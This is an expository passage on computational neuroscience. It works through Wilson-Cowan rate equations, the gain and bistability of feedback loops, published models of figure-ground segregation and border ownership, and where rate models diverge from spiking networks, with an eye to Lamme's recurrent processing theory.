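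In each equation, the first term on the right, −E or −I, makes activity decay towards rest, and the second adds the cells that are both sensitive and sufficiently excited. Modellers often replace k with 1, and many leave out the refractory term.

For the curves, Wilson and Cowan use a shifted logistic function,

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − θ))) − 1/(1 + e^(aθ)),

where θ is now the input at which the curve is steepest and a determines how steep it is. One of their examples has c₁ = 12, c₂ = 4, c₃ = 13 and c₄ = 11. The excitatory curve has a = 1.2 and θ = 2.8, and the inhibitory one has a = 1 and θ = 4. Both refractory periods are 1, and there is no outside input, so P = Q = 0. These values make kₑ = 0.966 and kᵢ = 0.982.

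In a steady state nothing changes, so both derivatives are zero. Solving the two equations numerically gives E = 0.440 and I = 0.226, which we can check:

- The excitatory cells receive 12 × 0.440 − 4 × 0.226 = 4.38. At that input Sₑ is 0.835, and (0.966 − 0.440) × 0.835 = 0.44, the value of E we started with.
- The inhibitory cells receive 13 × 0.440 − 11 × 0.226 = 3.23. At that input Sᵢ is 0.299, and (0.982 − 0.226) × 0.299 = 0.226, which is again the starting value.

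The patch stays active without external input because its excitatory cells keep exciting one another. When c₁ is set to zero, only the resting state remains.

These numbers imply unrealistically high firing rates. With r = 1, an E of 0.44 means that 44 percent of the excitatory cells are refractory at any moment. For a real refractory period of 1 to 2 milliseconds, each cell would have to fire 220 to 440 spikes per second, when 100 is already high for cortex. Wilson and Cowan set r to 1 for convenience, and they were interested in the kinds of behaviour the equations allow. But a model can have the form of a rate model without its variables matching the rates in any brain, so an emulation would need parameters fitted to measurements.

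### Which rate?

In this derivation, a rate is an average over a group of cells, smoothed over a few milliseconds. Chow and Karimipanah note that modellers often treat the same variable as the mean firing rate of one neuron. The curve S then gives a single cell's firing rate as a function of its input, rather than the proportion of cells whose thresholds lie below a given input.

Averaging a neuron's spikes over time is usually too slow for the brain to use. Neuronal Dynamics' *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes* gives the example of a fly, which can change direction within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus. In that time a neuron receives only one or two spikes from any one cell, too few to work out an average rate.

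An animal cannot use an average over trials, since a frog trying to catch a fly cannot wait for the fly to repeat its path. Experimenters use this average because recording one cell many times is easier than recording many cells once. It reflects a population's activity only if the brain contains many similar cells that receive the same stimulus.

A population average is available immediately, in a single trial, which makes it the most plausible of the three for the brain to use. Strictly, it requires identical cells with identical connections, but real groups are mixed. *Neuronal Dynamics* suggests that an average weighted according to the stimulus each cell prefers can sometimes replace a simple one.

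### Causes and correlates

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain uses a rate code or a spike-timing code. Brette thinks they should instead ask which quantity has a causal role in neural activity, because knowing that something varies with the stimulus does not tell us what it does. For example, the oxygen level in the blood of V1 varies with the tilt of a bar on a screen, much as firing rates do, yet nobody concludes that the brain computes with oxygen.

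On a spike-based view, firing rates vary with the stimulus but are only a by-product, like energy consumption. The particular spikes that reach a neuron determine its next spike. On a rate-based view, the rates themselves determine what happens next, and individual spikes are only a noisy way of transmitting them. A recording in which rates follow the stimulus is consistent with both views.

Brette divides the rate-based view into three claims: each neuron has a rate that may change over time, its spikes occur at random according to that rate, and the rate depends only on the rates of its input neurons. He considers the third claim the problem, because a neuron receives spikes, not rates, and many different spike patterns have the same rate.

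He illustrates this with two input neurons that fire together on every trial, but at different moments from one trial to the next. A cell that receives both spike trains from the same trial responds strongly. If an experimenter pairs one neuron's spikes from the first trial with the other's from the second, the average rates stay the same, but the spikes no longer coincide and the response disappears. The input rates therefore do not determine this cell's output rate.

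The same argument applies to the comparison with gases. Physicists knew the laws relating temperature, pressure and volume before they derived them from the motion of particles. Brette argues that for the brain, we have reasonably good models of how neurons interact through spikes but no established laws relating one rate to another. He regards the rate-based view as a convenient methodological assumption and puts the burden of proof on its defenders.

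Stephen Grossberg, who has built rate models of the brain since the 1960s, is much more confident in them. In *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks*, Grossberg (2025) holds that all rate models whose cells obey the membrane equations of neurophysiology can be converted into spiking models without losing explanatory power. This shows that a network of spiking neurons can carry out what a rate model describes, but it does not answer Brette's doubt that the spiking network in our heads can be converted into a rate model that behaves the same way.

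Brette may be too severe, since a rate model could be accurate enough for some circuits even if no general reduction exists. But his distinction matters for an emulation, because if rates are only correlates, a rate model could match the averaged activity of V1, including figure-ground modulation, while its variables interacted in ways that have no counterpart in the brain.

### Three grains

Rate models of visual cortex vary widely in their level of detail, and what a model loses depends on the level its builders choose. Three cases cover most of the range.

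- In case A, each visual area has one excitatory and one inhibitory unit.
- In case B, each area has such a pair for every combination of image position and preferred feature, for example one for edges tilted at 45 degrees just left of centre.
- In case C, each neuron has its own rate unit.

A rough calculation gives the number of units in a model of macaque visual cortex. If the two hemispheres together have 10,000 square millimetres of visual cortex, 1.5 millimetres thick, they contain about two billion neurons at Braun's density of 150,000 per cubic millimetre. Densities vary between areas and species, so this figure is reliable only to the nearest power of ten. For case B, each pair is assumed to cover a column of tissue 0.1 millimetres across. For case A, each hemisphere is assumed to have 30 to 40 areas.

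| Case | Neurons per excitatory-inhibitory pair | Units for macaque visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 30 million | About 100 |
| B | About 2,000 | About a million |
| C | No pairs; one neuron per unit | About a billion |

Whole-brain modellers commonly use case A. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics*, for instance, gives each brain region one Wilson-Cowan pair and links the regions through their excitatory units. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI)* describes the Wilson-Cowan model as one of a cortical microcolumn, a narrow column of cells, and then extends it to a network of brain regions. The equations are the same at both scales, but their justification differs. Wilson and Cowan assumed cells that lie close together and respond alike, but cells across V1 respond to different parts of the scene. When a face appears in one corner of the image, some of them become much more active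 while others barely change.

Case A is therefore too coarse to show figure-ground modulation, however accurate its feedback, because it has only one excitatory value for all the cells of V1. Adding units solves this problem.

Case B is closest to what Wilson and Cowan derived. A column of about 2,000 neighbouring cells with similar preferences is close to their patch of cortex, and a separate pair for each position lets activity differ between a figure and its background. Neighbouring cells still differ in ways the model leaves out, and cells that share inputs may have correlated activity.

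Case C has the finest grain but is the furthest from the original derivation. A single neuron has no population to average over and no spread of thresholds to smooth its response, so the smoothness has to come from its inputs, whose fluctuations may cancel if there are enough of them. If each input's standard deviation equals its mean, the average of 8,000 independent inputs fluctuates by about 1 percent. However, Cowan and colleagues estimate that, because of redundancy, a cortical neuron has effective connections from only about 80 others, and the average of 80 such inputs fluctuates by about 11 percent.

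The rate in case C also has to describe the 10 milliseconds in which the feedforward sweep passes through V1. A unit might have a value of 30 spikes per second during that time. The real neuron would fire in about three out of ten presentations of the image and stay silent in the others. In the model, the unit sends three-tenths of a spike to every cell it connects to every time, which never happens in the brain.

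## How feedback loops behave in rate equations

The loop in the Wilson-Cowan example runs inside one patch of cortex, but Lamme's loops also run between areas. Two rate equations can represent a loop between areas and are simple enough to solve exactly. The solution gives a precise definition of loop strength.

### Two areas in a loop

Let L be the firing rate of a group of cells in a lower area, for example V1 cells whose receptive fields lie inside a figure. Let H be the rate of a group in a higher area that responds to the figure as a whole. The image drives L, L drives H, and H feeds back to L:

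τ dL/dt = −L + [D + bH]₊

τ dH/dt = −H + [aL]₊

The time constant τ is 10 milliseconds for both groups. D is the drive from the eye, which by itself would bring L to 20 spikes per second (20 hertz, Hz). The forward weight a is 1, so H tends towards the same rate as L. The feedback weight b is 0.5, so every spike per second in H adds half a spike per second to L's input. The brackets [ ]₊ replace negative values with zero, because a rate cannot be negative. Modellers call such units threshold-linear because they are silent below a threshold (here zero) and respond in proportion to their input above it.

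Both groups start at zero, and the image appears at time zero. The table compares L with a version of L that gets the same drive but no feedback.

| Time (ms) | L with feedback (Hz) | L without feedback (Hz) | H, with feedback to L (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 32.1 | 19.9 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 38.2 | 20.0 | 37.4 |
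| Steady state | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Feedback makes almost no difference at first, because H sends nothing back until L activates it. At 10 milliseconds H has reached 5.5 Hz and adds only 2.7 Hz to a drive of 20. By 50 milliseconds the two versions of L fire at very different rates. If the version with feedback represents V1 cells on a figure and the version without it represents cells on the background, the two columns follow the time course of figure-ground modulation.

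The loop in the example is faster than a cortical loop, partly because its signals take no time to travel. With a delay of 10 milliseconds in each direction, L would respond identically with and without feedback for the first 20 milliseconds. Slower cells in the higher area would also delay the effect of feedback. If H had a time constant of 50 milliseconds, L would fire at 24.7 Hz after 50 milliseconds instead of 32.1 Hz, though it would still end up at 40 Hz.

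If the image disappears after 20 milliseconds, L peaks at 20.8 Hz. H is then at 13.4 Hz and feeds back only 6.7 Hz to L, too little to sustain L's rate. By 50 milliseconds L has fallen to 6.3 Hz, whereas it would have reached 32.1 Hz if the image had stayed. So with a short exposure L reaches only about the rate it could have reached without feedback, and the extra response that depends on the loop never develops. Something similar may happen in backward masking, although the mask would also drive L.

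### Loop gain

The loop gain g is the factor by which a signal is multiplied in one trip around the loop. Here it is a × b = 0.5. In the steady state H = aL, so L = D + bH = D + gL, which gives

L = D / (1 − g).

With a gain of 0.5, the loop doubles the response. The drive contributes 20 Hz, the signal's first trip around the loop adds 10, the next adds 5, then 2.5 and so on, and the sum approaches 40 Hz.

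To find out how long this takes, let x and y be the distances of L and H from their steady values. While both rates are positive,

τ dx/dt = −x + by

τ dy/dt = −y + ax.

We look for solutions in which x and y shrink together, in proportion to e^(−t/T). For these, dx/dt = −x/T and dy/dt = −y/T, so the equations become

(1 − τ/T) x = by and (1 − τ/T) y = ax.

Multiplying the two and cancelling xy leaves (1 − τ/T)² = ab = g. This has two solutions, T = τ/(1 − √g) and T = τ/(1 + √g). For our loop they are 34.1 and 5.9 milliseconds, and the full response is

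L(t) = 40 − 34.1 e^(−t/34.1) − 5.9 e^(−t/5.9).

The slow term determines the loop's speed. The square root appears because the loop contains two groups of cells, each of which adds its own lag. A single group that excited itself with the same gain would have a time constant of τ/(1 − g), or 20 milliseconds.

| Loop gain g | Amplification 1/(1 − g) | Slow time constant (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
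| 0.25 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 195 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 2,000 |

The more such a loop amplifies its input, the more slowly it responds. A gain of 0.9 would multiply the drive by ten, but the response would take several hundred milliseconds to build up, longer than we usually look at one spot before moving our eyes. At high gains, amplification is also sensitive to small changes in gain, and going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

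The table bears on Lamme's phrase "of sufficient strength". As the gain rises from 0 towards 1, amplification increases smoothly, and the equations contain no threshold between weak and strong loops. If consciousness begins at some gain below 1, something other than the loop's behaviour has to determine that value.

Lamme also wants the cells in a loop to stay selective, and whether they do depends on how feedback enters the equation. Suppose two L cells have drives of 20 and 10 Hz, and H follows their average. If feedback adds to the input with a weight of 0.5, H settles at 30 and the two cells reach 35 and 25. The ratio of their rates falls from 2 to 1.4, so they are less selective. If feedback instead multiplies the input, so that each cell's rate is its drive times (1 + H/30), H again settles at 30, but the cells reach 40 and 20 and their ratio is unchanged.

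Modellers call multiplicative feedback modulatory. However strong it is, it cannot activate a cell that has no other drive, whereas additive feedback can. *Extraction of Surface-Related Features in a Recurrent Model of V1-V2 Interactions* gives this as a basic difference between its network and those of Stephen Grossberg and colleagues, in which additive feedback can create activity in V1 where the eye sends no signal. Such activity is unwelcome when we look at a blank wall, but the Kanizsa figures that Lamme uses as evidence make us see edges where there is nothing to drive a cell, so a purely modulatory loop would need some other source for those edges.

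### Two stable states

When the loop gain exceeds 1, each trip around the loop amplifies activity, so in the linear equations activity would grow without limit. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so we give H a ceiling of 50 Hz. We also give it a threshold, so it stays silent until L exceeds 30 Hz. Between the threshold and the ceiling, H tends towards 2(L − 30). We now set the feedback weight to 1, which makes the loop gain 2 in that range and zero outside it.

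With the same drive of 20 Hz, the equations have three steady states.

- L = 20 and H = 0. L is below H's threshold, so the loop is silent.
- L = 40 and H = 20. Here H = 2 × (40 − 30), and L = 20 + 20.
- L = 70 and H = 50. H has reached its ceiling, and L = 20 + 50.

After a small disturbance, activity stays near the lowest state because H does not react, or near the highest state because H cannot fire any faster. The middle state is unstable. If L rises from 40 to 41, H rises toward 22, which pushes L up further, until both reach the highest state. If L drops to 39, both fall to the lowest state. The same image can therefore produce 20 Hz or 70 Hz in the same cells, depending on what happened just before.

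A brief extra input can move the loop from one state to the other. If the silent loop receives 30 Hz of additional drive for 10 milliseconds, L rises to about 40 Hz, but H is still at 5 Hz, and both fall back when the extra drive stops. The boost must last about 14 milliseconds to switch the loop to the active state. After a 20-millisecond boost, the loop keeps rising to 70 Hz on the original drive. Both states exist when the drive is between 5 and 30 Hz. Above that range only the active state remains, and below it only the silent one, so this loop switches off when the image goes away.

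The Wilson-Cowan example with its steady state at E = 0.44 is bistable in the same sense. Its resting state is also stable, and once active, the patch would stay active after the stimulus ended.

The jump resembles ignition, Dehaene's name for the sudden brain-wide spread that his theory requires. Large-scale rate models of monkey cortex, which link dozens of areas, address this widespread ignition rather than the local loops of Lamme's theory. The mathematics of a threshold crossing is the same, but the loops differ in extent. A loop between V1 and V4 with a gain of 0.5 never ignites, and the two theories disagree about whether it could be enough for seeing. A model that reproduces ignition therefore does not favor either theory unless we also know whether people see anything when only the local loop is active.

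A gain above 1 would at least give Lamme a natural boundary between weak and strong loops, but he has not proposed it, and it would awkwardly require figure-ground modulation to be all-or-none on each trial. We cannot check this from trial averages, because a mixture of 20 Hz and 70 Hz trials can have the same average as trials at a steady rate in between.

### Filling in a figure

A model that detects a figure needs at least one loop for each position in the image and, unlike the pair of areas, must meet two conflicting demands. To find the boundary of a textured square, cells that respond to similar lines at neighbouring positions should inhibit each other, so that cells along the edge, which have fewer similar neighbours, stand out. To group the inside of the square into one surface, similar cells should support each other. *Figure-ground segregation in a recurrent network architecture*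 (2002), by Roelfsema, Lamme and others, presents a model that resolves this conflict by assigning the two tasks to different layers of one network. According to the abstract, the boundaries produce an early enhancement and the whole figure a later one, and the time course matches recordings from intact animals and animals with cortical lesions.

Jehee, Roelfsema and colleagues, with Lamme as senior author, extended this model in *Interactions between higher and lower visual areas improve shape selectivity* (2007). Each unit's rate is a continuous variable that stands for the mean activity of a pool of similar neurons, as in the Wilson-Cowan derivation. The network has five areas, named after V1, V2, V4, and TEO and TE in the temporal lobe. The model's V1 covers the image with 64 × 64 positions, each with one unit for left-tilted lines and one for right-tilted lines. Each higher area has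 a quarter as many positions as the one below, so TE has 4 × 4.

Every area has a feedforward layer and a feedback layer. Within the feedforward layer, neighbouring units that prefer the same tilt inhibit each other. Units in the feedback layer excite units with the same preference in the area below and inhibit those with the opposite preference. Feedback is modulatory where it meets the signal from the eye, multiplying the feedforward input instead of adding to it. Feedback units are five times slower than feedforward units. A saturating S-shaped curve limits all activity, and a slower inhibitory process makes responses fade after their first peak, as they do in real visual cells.

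Jehee and colleagues first ran the network without feedback. They showed it a square, a cross and a bar, each defined only by the tilt of its lines. V1 units on the boundary responded most strongly, while units inside the figure responded no more than units on the background. V1 cells in monkeys with damaged higher visual areas behave the same way. The boundary signal became coarser from area to area until, in TE, it was a single blob. TE responses distinguished the bar from the other two shapes, which have longer outlines, but not the square from the cross, whose outlines are equally long.

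With feedback switched on, the blob of activity in TE spread back to lower areas. V1 activity gradually filled the inside of the figure and stopped at its edges, even though the feedback was blurred. The square's larger bright area then gave TE more input than the cross's, and TE units began to distinguish the two shapes. The signals for outline and area peaked 66 milliseconds apart. In monkeys, face-selective cells signal a face's identity about 51 milliseconds after they signal that it is a face, with a spread of 39 milliseconds across cells, so the model's delay is at least plausible.

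Jehee and colleagues mapped how the network behaves with different connection weights and chose values that make V1 units respond like real ones, first to edges and later to surfaces. They also set the length of a time step to fit the V1 time course. The agreement in V1 is therefore partly a result of these choices. The late selectivity in TE is better evidence, because they did not tune the weights for it and it appeared with all the weights that gave correct V1 behavior.

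The same weights also produced crowding, which is difficulty identifying a shape when others are close by. When squares and crosses were close together, TE units responded identically regardless of which positions the squares and crosses occupied, though they still distinguished four squares from two squares and two crosses. V1 filled in each shape accurately. People in crowding experiments likewise report the average of a group but not its members, yet the unidentified members can leave aftereffects.

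This is an odd case for recurrent processing theory because the model's V1 shows the sign of feedback that Lamme looks for, separately for each shape, while the top of the visual hierarchy no longer represents the shapes. If loops make the V1 signal conscious, a viewer may experience the details of a crowded cross without being able to say that it is a cross. If the viewer does not experience those details, accurate filling-in can happen unconsciously.

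The model represents only two line orientations, and no colours, motions or faces. Real TE cells respond to some textured shapes in an almost all-or-none way, but the model's TE units do not. A unit in its feedforward layer both excites the next area and inhibits its neighbours, whereas most real neurons do only one or the other. The version that Jehee and colleagues call feedforward also contains horizontal connections, which count as recurrent in Lamme's theory. They removed and restored only the feedback between areas, so the comparison does not show how a network with no loops would behave.

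### Which side owns an edge

When one object partly covers another, the edge between them belongs to the object in front. Some cells in V2 signal this ownership. Such a cell may fire more strongly when the object lies to the right of an edge than to the left, even though the edge inside its receptive field is identical. As with figure-ground modulation, the information must come from outside the receptive field.

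Several models explain this with a feedback loop. In *Boundary assignment in a recurrent network architecture* (2007), also by Jehee, Lamme and Roelfsema, a higher area with large receptive fields gathers context and returns it through feedback. Hu and Niebur (2017), in *A recurrent neural model for proto-object based contour integration and figure-ground segregation*, use grouping cells, which collect signals from edges that could together enclose an object and send modulatory feedback to the cells that excited them. Speed is one reason to prefer feedback over horizontal connections. Fibres between areas conduct about ten times faster, and ownership signals appear too soon for a slow relay across V2.

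Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes*, ran such a network on photographs. Each edge has a pair of border cells, one for an object on each side. Both cells get the same input, so they start with the same activity. Grouping cells with ring-shaped receptive fields of several sizes then respond to edges that curve around them, and their feedback raises the activity of one cell in each pair and lowers that of the other. The total stays fixed, so the loop redistributes activity without amplifying it. For example, a pair that starts at 20 and 20 might end at 30 and 10. Because each pair starts balanced, the whole ownership signal in this model comes from the loop.

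Hu and colleagues computed one pass forward and one pass back, rather than using differential equations. They repeated this ten times and found that the result stopped changing after two or three rounds. Applied to the first example above, the same procedure would take L through 20, 30, 35 and 37.5 on its way to 40. The corresponding rate equations reach the same end point by a different path, and the steps in this procedure have no duration of their own. Hu and colleagues assume that a round takes about 10 milliseconds, which puts the ownership signal 20 to 30 milliseconds after the first response. Recordings show it at about 30 milliseconds, which is encouraging, but the match depends on that assumption.

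On a standard set of photographs, the model assigned 71.5 percent of edges to the side that human judges had chosen. The best trained computer-vision program in the comparison reached 74.7 percent, and people agreed with each other on 83.9 percent. The model had fewer than ten adjustable parameters and no training, so fitting contributed little to its score. It was worse than competing models at finding contours.

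Agreement with individual neurons was weaker. Of 140 recorded cells, Hu and colleagues selected the 13 that most consistently preferred the same side across scenes. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of preference, the model's similarity to these cells averaged 0.44, while the cells' similarity to each other averaged 0.54. The researchers call the model indistinguishable from the cells, but their test treated any difference below 0.25 as negligible, which is generous for numbers of this size. On average, the model explained about a quarter of the non-noise variation in these cells' ownership signals and much less across all 140 (0.24 and 0.14 in the text, 0.21 and 0.08 in a figure caption). The low value for the full set is partly expected, since many V2 cells probably do other work, but an emulation would have to reproduce those cells too.

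### Attention and hidden objects

The published model closest to the two-area example is in *Attentional Recruitment of Inter-Areal Recurrent Networks for Selective Gain Control* (Hahnloser, Douglas and Hepp, 2002). It connects a lower and a higher area of threshold-linear rate units with excitation in both directions, and the lower area also has inhibitory cells. Visual input rarely overcomes the threshold of the higher cells. Attention to a place cancels the threshold for the cells that cover it, which closes their loop with the lower area.

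In one simulation, three higher cells responded to two dots, and the middle cell's receptive field covered both. Attending to the left dot recruited the left and middle cells. Feedback from the left cell amplified the lower area's response to the left dot, so the middle cell responded mainly to that dot. The middle cell received the same attentional input whichever dot was attended to, but its response depended on which other cell was also sending feedback to the lower area.

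With stronger recruitment, the network could lock onto a stimulus and keep responding as if the distractor were absent. This behavior resembles the two stable states but is selective for a stimulus. When two stimuli were side by side, locking on required more than about 20 recruited pairs of higher cells. When a faint stimulus was close to its distractor, its contrast had to be at least a fifth of the distractor's, even with 32 pairs.

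When Hahnloser and colleagues weakened the excitatory feedback by 4 percent, recruiting the higher cells suppressed the lower area's response instead of enhancing it, though cells competed as sharply as before. Excitatory and inhibitory feedback had nearly cancelled, so this small change reversed the net effect. An emulation whose connection strengths were off by a few percent might therefore have all the right loops but get the sign of their effect wrong.

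The model also conflicts with Lamme's view that loops do not depend on attention, because in this network the loop between the areas is inactive for an unattended stimulus. That result follows from the threshold Hahnloser and colleagues chose, so the simulation is not evidence against Lamme. With a lower threshold, the same equations would let the loops run without attention.

Masking gives a more direct comparison with human vision. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, asked volunteers to sort briefly shown objects such as keys, fish and trumpets into six categories. Some pictures were largely covered by grey blobs or had very low contrast, and on some trials a mask followed after 100 milliseconds. The mask impaired recognition of degraded pictures more than clear ones.

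A network with excitatory feedback between temporal and lower visual areas behaved the same way. A clear picture drove the temporal units to the correct pattern within about 20 processing cycles, after which a mask had little effect. When half of the object was hidden, the first response was weak and ambiguous. The temporal units then strengthened the lower ones, which returned a better signal, and the correct category won only after many more cycles. A mask at cycle 20 stopped this process, much as removing the drive stops the rise of L. Without feedback connections, the network never completed the hidden object.

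The researchers chose the model's mask delay to fit the human data, so the match in timing is not independent evidence for the model. The interaction between masks and hidden parts is more convincing, because it appeared across a wide range of delays. It also suggests a complication for the theory, because if we need so little feedback to recognize clear pictures, then loops help mainly with difficult images, yet we see clear pictures best. Lamme would say that recognition and seeing are different, and that loops run for clear pictures too.

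### Similar responses from other mechanisms

Rate models can therefore reproduce, without simulating spikes, the main signs of recurrent processing that physiologists have recorded as average firing: a late enhancement inside figures that disappears without feedback, ownership signals that depend on distant context, and a build-up that a mask can interrupt. But a matching response does not prove that a loop between areas produces it.

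*Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (Supèr, Romeo and Keil, 2010) describes a three-layer spiking network without feedback. Inhibition from the surround was enough for the network to separate figures from their background and signal which side owned an edge. Spikes and loops are therefore separate properties of a model, since this network does work that Lamme attributes to loops without having any, and rate networks can do that work with loops but no spikes.

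*Global effects in Figure/Ground segregation by a model with only local interactions* models border ownership in yet another way. Its cells have small receptive fields and interact only with close neighbours, so information about the figure spreads through repeated short steps. The network has no feedback from higher areas, but its horizontal loops still make it recurrent in Lamme's sense. Horizontal fibres are slow, which makes the model a doubtful account of the brain, but it shows that an emulation could organise a scene through loops in a different place from the brain's.

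The most abstract case is *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026), which starts from a statistical problem rather than a circuit. Its program estimates which features are present at each point of a photograph, groups the points into segments, uses the segments to improve the feature estimates, and repeats. The average of each estimate represents a neuron's firing rate, and its uncertainty represents the variability of that neuron's response. Without any parameters fitted to neural data, the program produced a quick initial peak in firing, a slower decline, and a gradual fall in variability, all of which V1 cells show when an image stays still. The program has no areas connected by fibres, only steps of a calculation that feed into each other. It matches V1 in the general form of the response, which very different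 circuits could also produce.

Physiologists have to infer loops from responses like these, but modelers specify a rate model's connections and so know whether it has a loop. They can also cut the feedback while leaving the forward connections intact, as Lamme hopes to do in a living brain. Jehee and colleagues did this easily and learned how the feedback affects the responses of TE. The experiment could not show whether the model saw anything, because the model gives no reports that cutting the feedback could abolish, and we could not establish independently of the theory that it has any experience.

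It remains uncertain which loops count. L and H exchange signals and settle into a joint state that neither would reach alone. If recurrent processing among sensory areas is enough for experience, and if it makes no difference that these "areas" are two variables, then the two-line example at the start of this section sees something whenever a computer runs it. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Lamme's search for a missing ingredient shows that he would not either. The network of Jehee and colleagues has a better claim to seeing, because it separates a figure from its background and fills in its surface. But L and H also form a loop, so any advantage of the larger network must come from its organised scene and greater number of possible states.

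## Where rate models and spiking networks behave differently

The rate networks that reproduce figure-ground modulation were built from equations for average activity and never contained spikes. A spiking network with the same connections may respond faster, oscillate where the rate network settles into a steady state, or change state by chance. Whether it does so depends on how many cells each average covers, how irregularly and independently those cells fire, and how quickly their input changes.

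### When averages are accurate

Cortical cells tend to fire irregularly. A common explanation is that each cell receives a lot of excitation and nearly as much inhibition, so its voltage hovers a little below threshold and the cell fires when a random fluctuation carries it over. According to *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, spiking networks with this balance naturally fire irregularly and without synchrony, which resembles the spontaneous activity of living cortex.

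Modellers measure how irregularly a cell fires with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps between its spikes divided by the average gap. The CV is 0 for a cell that fires at perfectly regular intervals and 1 for a cell that fires completely at random.

A rate model is more accurate when cells fire irregularly, because irregular firing keeps them out of step. Suppose an input makes a thousand cells fire at the same moment, and each cell then fires about every 50 milliseconds. If the gaps between spikes have a CV of 0, the cells stay synchronized. With a CV of 0.1, their second spikes have a spread of 5 milliseconds. The spread grows with the square root of the number of gaps, so it takes about six gaps to reach 12.5 milliseconds, a quarter of a gap. With a CV of 0.7, the second spikes already have a spread of 35 milliseconds, so the cells are no longer firing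 together.

Ostojic and Brunel (2011), in *From Spiking Neuron Models to Linear-Nonlinear Models*, tried to predict a simulated spiking neuron's firing rate by smoothing its input signal over time and applying a response curve. The neuron received the same signal on every trial, plus random background input that differed between trials, and they averaged its spikes over trials to get its rate at each moment. In one example, the prediction had a correlation of 0.92 with the neuron's rate, compared with 0.78 for the raw signal. The predictions got worse when the background input was very weak and when the signal was strong enough to drive the neuron to hundreds of spikes per second.

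How closely the two kinds of model agree also depends on how fast the input changes. According to *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks*, the standard rate equation approximates a network well only on long time scales, where smoothing has removed the fast changes and the remaining fluctuations are small. In the paper's simulations, which used a finer time scale, the spike counts had a skewed distribution that the equation could not reproduce.

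### The same rate from different spikes

A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second fires in one out of every ten 5-millisecond bins. If 100 such neurons fire independently, about ten of them fire in any bin, and two given neurons both fire in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the bins. If all 100 instead fire together once every 50 milliseconds, each still fires 20 spikes per second, but two given neurons both fire in 10 percent of the bins.

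We can also spread the same number of spikes over smaller volleys, with 50 cells firing every 25 milliseconds. The 50 cells could be a new random half each time, or two fixed halves could take turns.

| Firing pattern | Average rate (Hz) | Rate of the group in 5 ms bins (Hz) | Bins in which two given cells both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cells | 20 | About 20, typically off by 6 | 1% |
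| All 100 cells every 50 ms | 20 | 200 in one bin out of ten, otherwise 0 | 10% |
| A random 50 cells every 25 ms | 20 | 100 in one bin out of five, otherwise 0 | 5% |
| Two fixed halves taking turns, 25 ms apart | 20 | 100 in one bin out of five, otherwise 0 | 10% within a half, 0% across halves |

Sampling the population rate every 5 milliseconds reveals the volleys, which averaging over 50 milliseconds would hide. But the population rate doesn't show which cells fired, so it is identical at every moment in the last two patterns, even though the cells form two stable groups in only one of them.

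A modeller who knows the two groups of cells can give each group its own unit, and the two units will then take turns. This doesn't work if the cells regroup from one image to the next. Only a model with a unit for every cell could follow the changing groups, and each unit would have to jump to 200 Hz for 5 milliseconds and then drop back to zero, at the right moment on each trial, which would effectively make it a spiking neuron. Even this fails if the modeller fits the units to rates averaged over many trials, because the volleys come at different moments on different trials and average out to a steady 20 Hz.

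These differences can affect the cells downstream. Suppose a target cell fires whenever at least 20 of the 100 cells fire in the same bin. Independent cells reach that number in about 0.2 percent of the bins, so the target fires about 0.4 spikes per second. If all 100 cells instead fire together every 50 milliseconds, the target fires 20 spikes per second, fifty times as many, from the same average input. Real cells depend less sharply on coincident input, so the difference would usually be smaller.

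### Onsets, ringing and chance

A rate model smooths its input, so it responds gradually to a sudden change. With the 20-millisecond time constant of a typical cell membrane, a rate unit reaches only 39 percent of its final response in the first 10 milliseconds, which is all the time the feedforward sweep spends at each level. Whether a real population is equally slow depends on its noise. *Neuronal Dynamics* describes a simulation of spiking cells with the same time constant, in which the population jumped to its new rate almost at once when the background noise varied slowly, over about 10 milliseconds, but rose smoothly and fairly slowly when the noise changed from instant to instant. The moving time window in the Wilson-Cowan equations adds a second round of smoothing, so the textbook advises against using them in that form.

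When there is little noise, spiking cells also ring. A sudden increase in input makes many cells fire at nearly the same moment. They reset together and reach threshold together again one interspike interval later, so the population rate rises and falls until irregular firing desynchronizes the cells. Schaffer, Ostojic and Abbott (2013), in *A Complex-Valued Firing-Rate Model That Approximates the Dynamics of Spiking Networks*, found that the frequency of this ringing equals the steady firing rate, so cells that settle at 50 spikes per second produce a peak every 20 milliseconds. A standard rate equation approaches its steady value smoothly, whatever its time constant.

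Ringing lasts longest when firing is regular. At 50 spikes per second and a CV of 0.1, the volleys would remain recognisable for six gaps between spikes, or about 120 milliseconds, which extends into the period when figure-ground modulation begins. Schaffer and colleagues note that noise in cortex tends to be high but drops significantly when a stimulus arrives. A simple rate model of visual cortex is therefore likely to make its largest errors just after an image appears. These errors would fall mostly within the feedforward sweep, which Lamme considers unconscious, but the sweep also sets the starting point for the recurrent loops.

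Such errors are more serious in loops because the output returns as input. *Neuronal Dynamics* shows that a rate equation for a group of cells that excite each other gets the steady states right but can be wrong about whether they are stable. In the spiking network, the high or low state may give way to an oscillation. If synapses act instantaneously, the rate equation for one group has only one variable, so its solution cannot oscillate. In the rate equations, the bistable loop held its cells at 70 Hz on an unchanged image, but a spiking version could either hold that rate or burst on and off.

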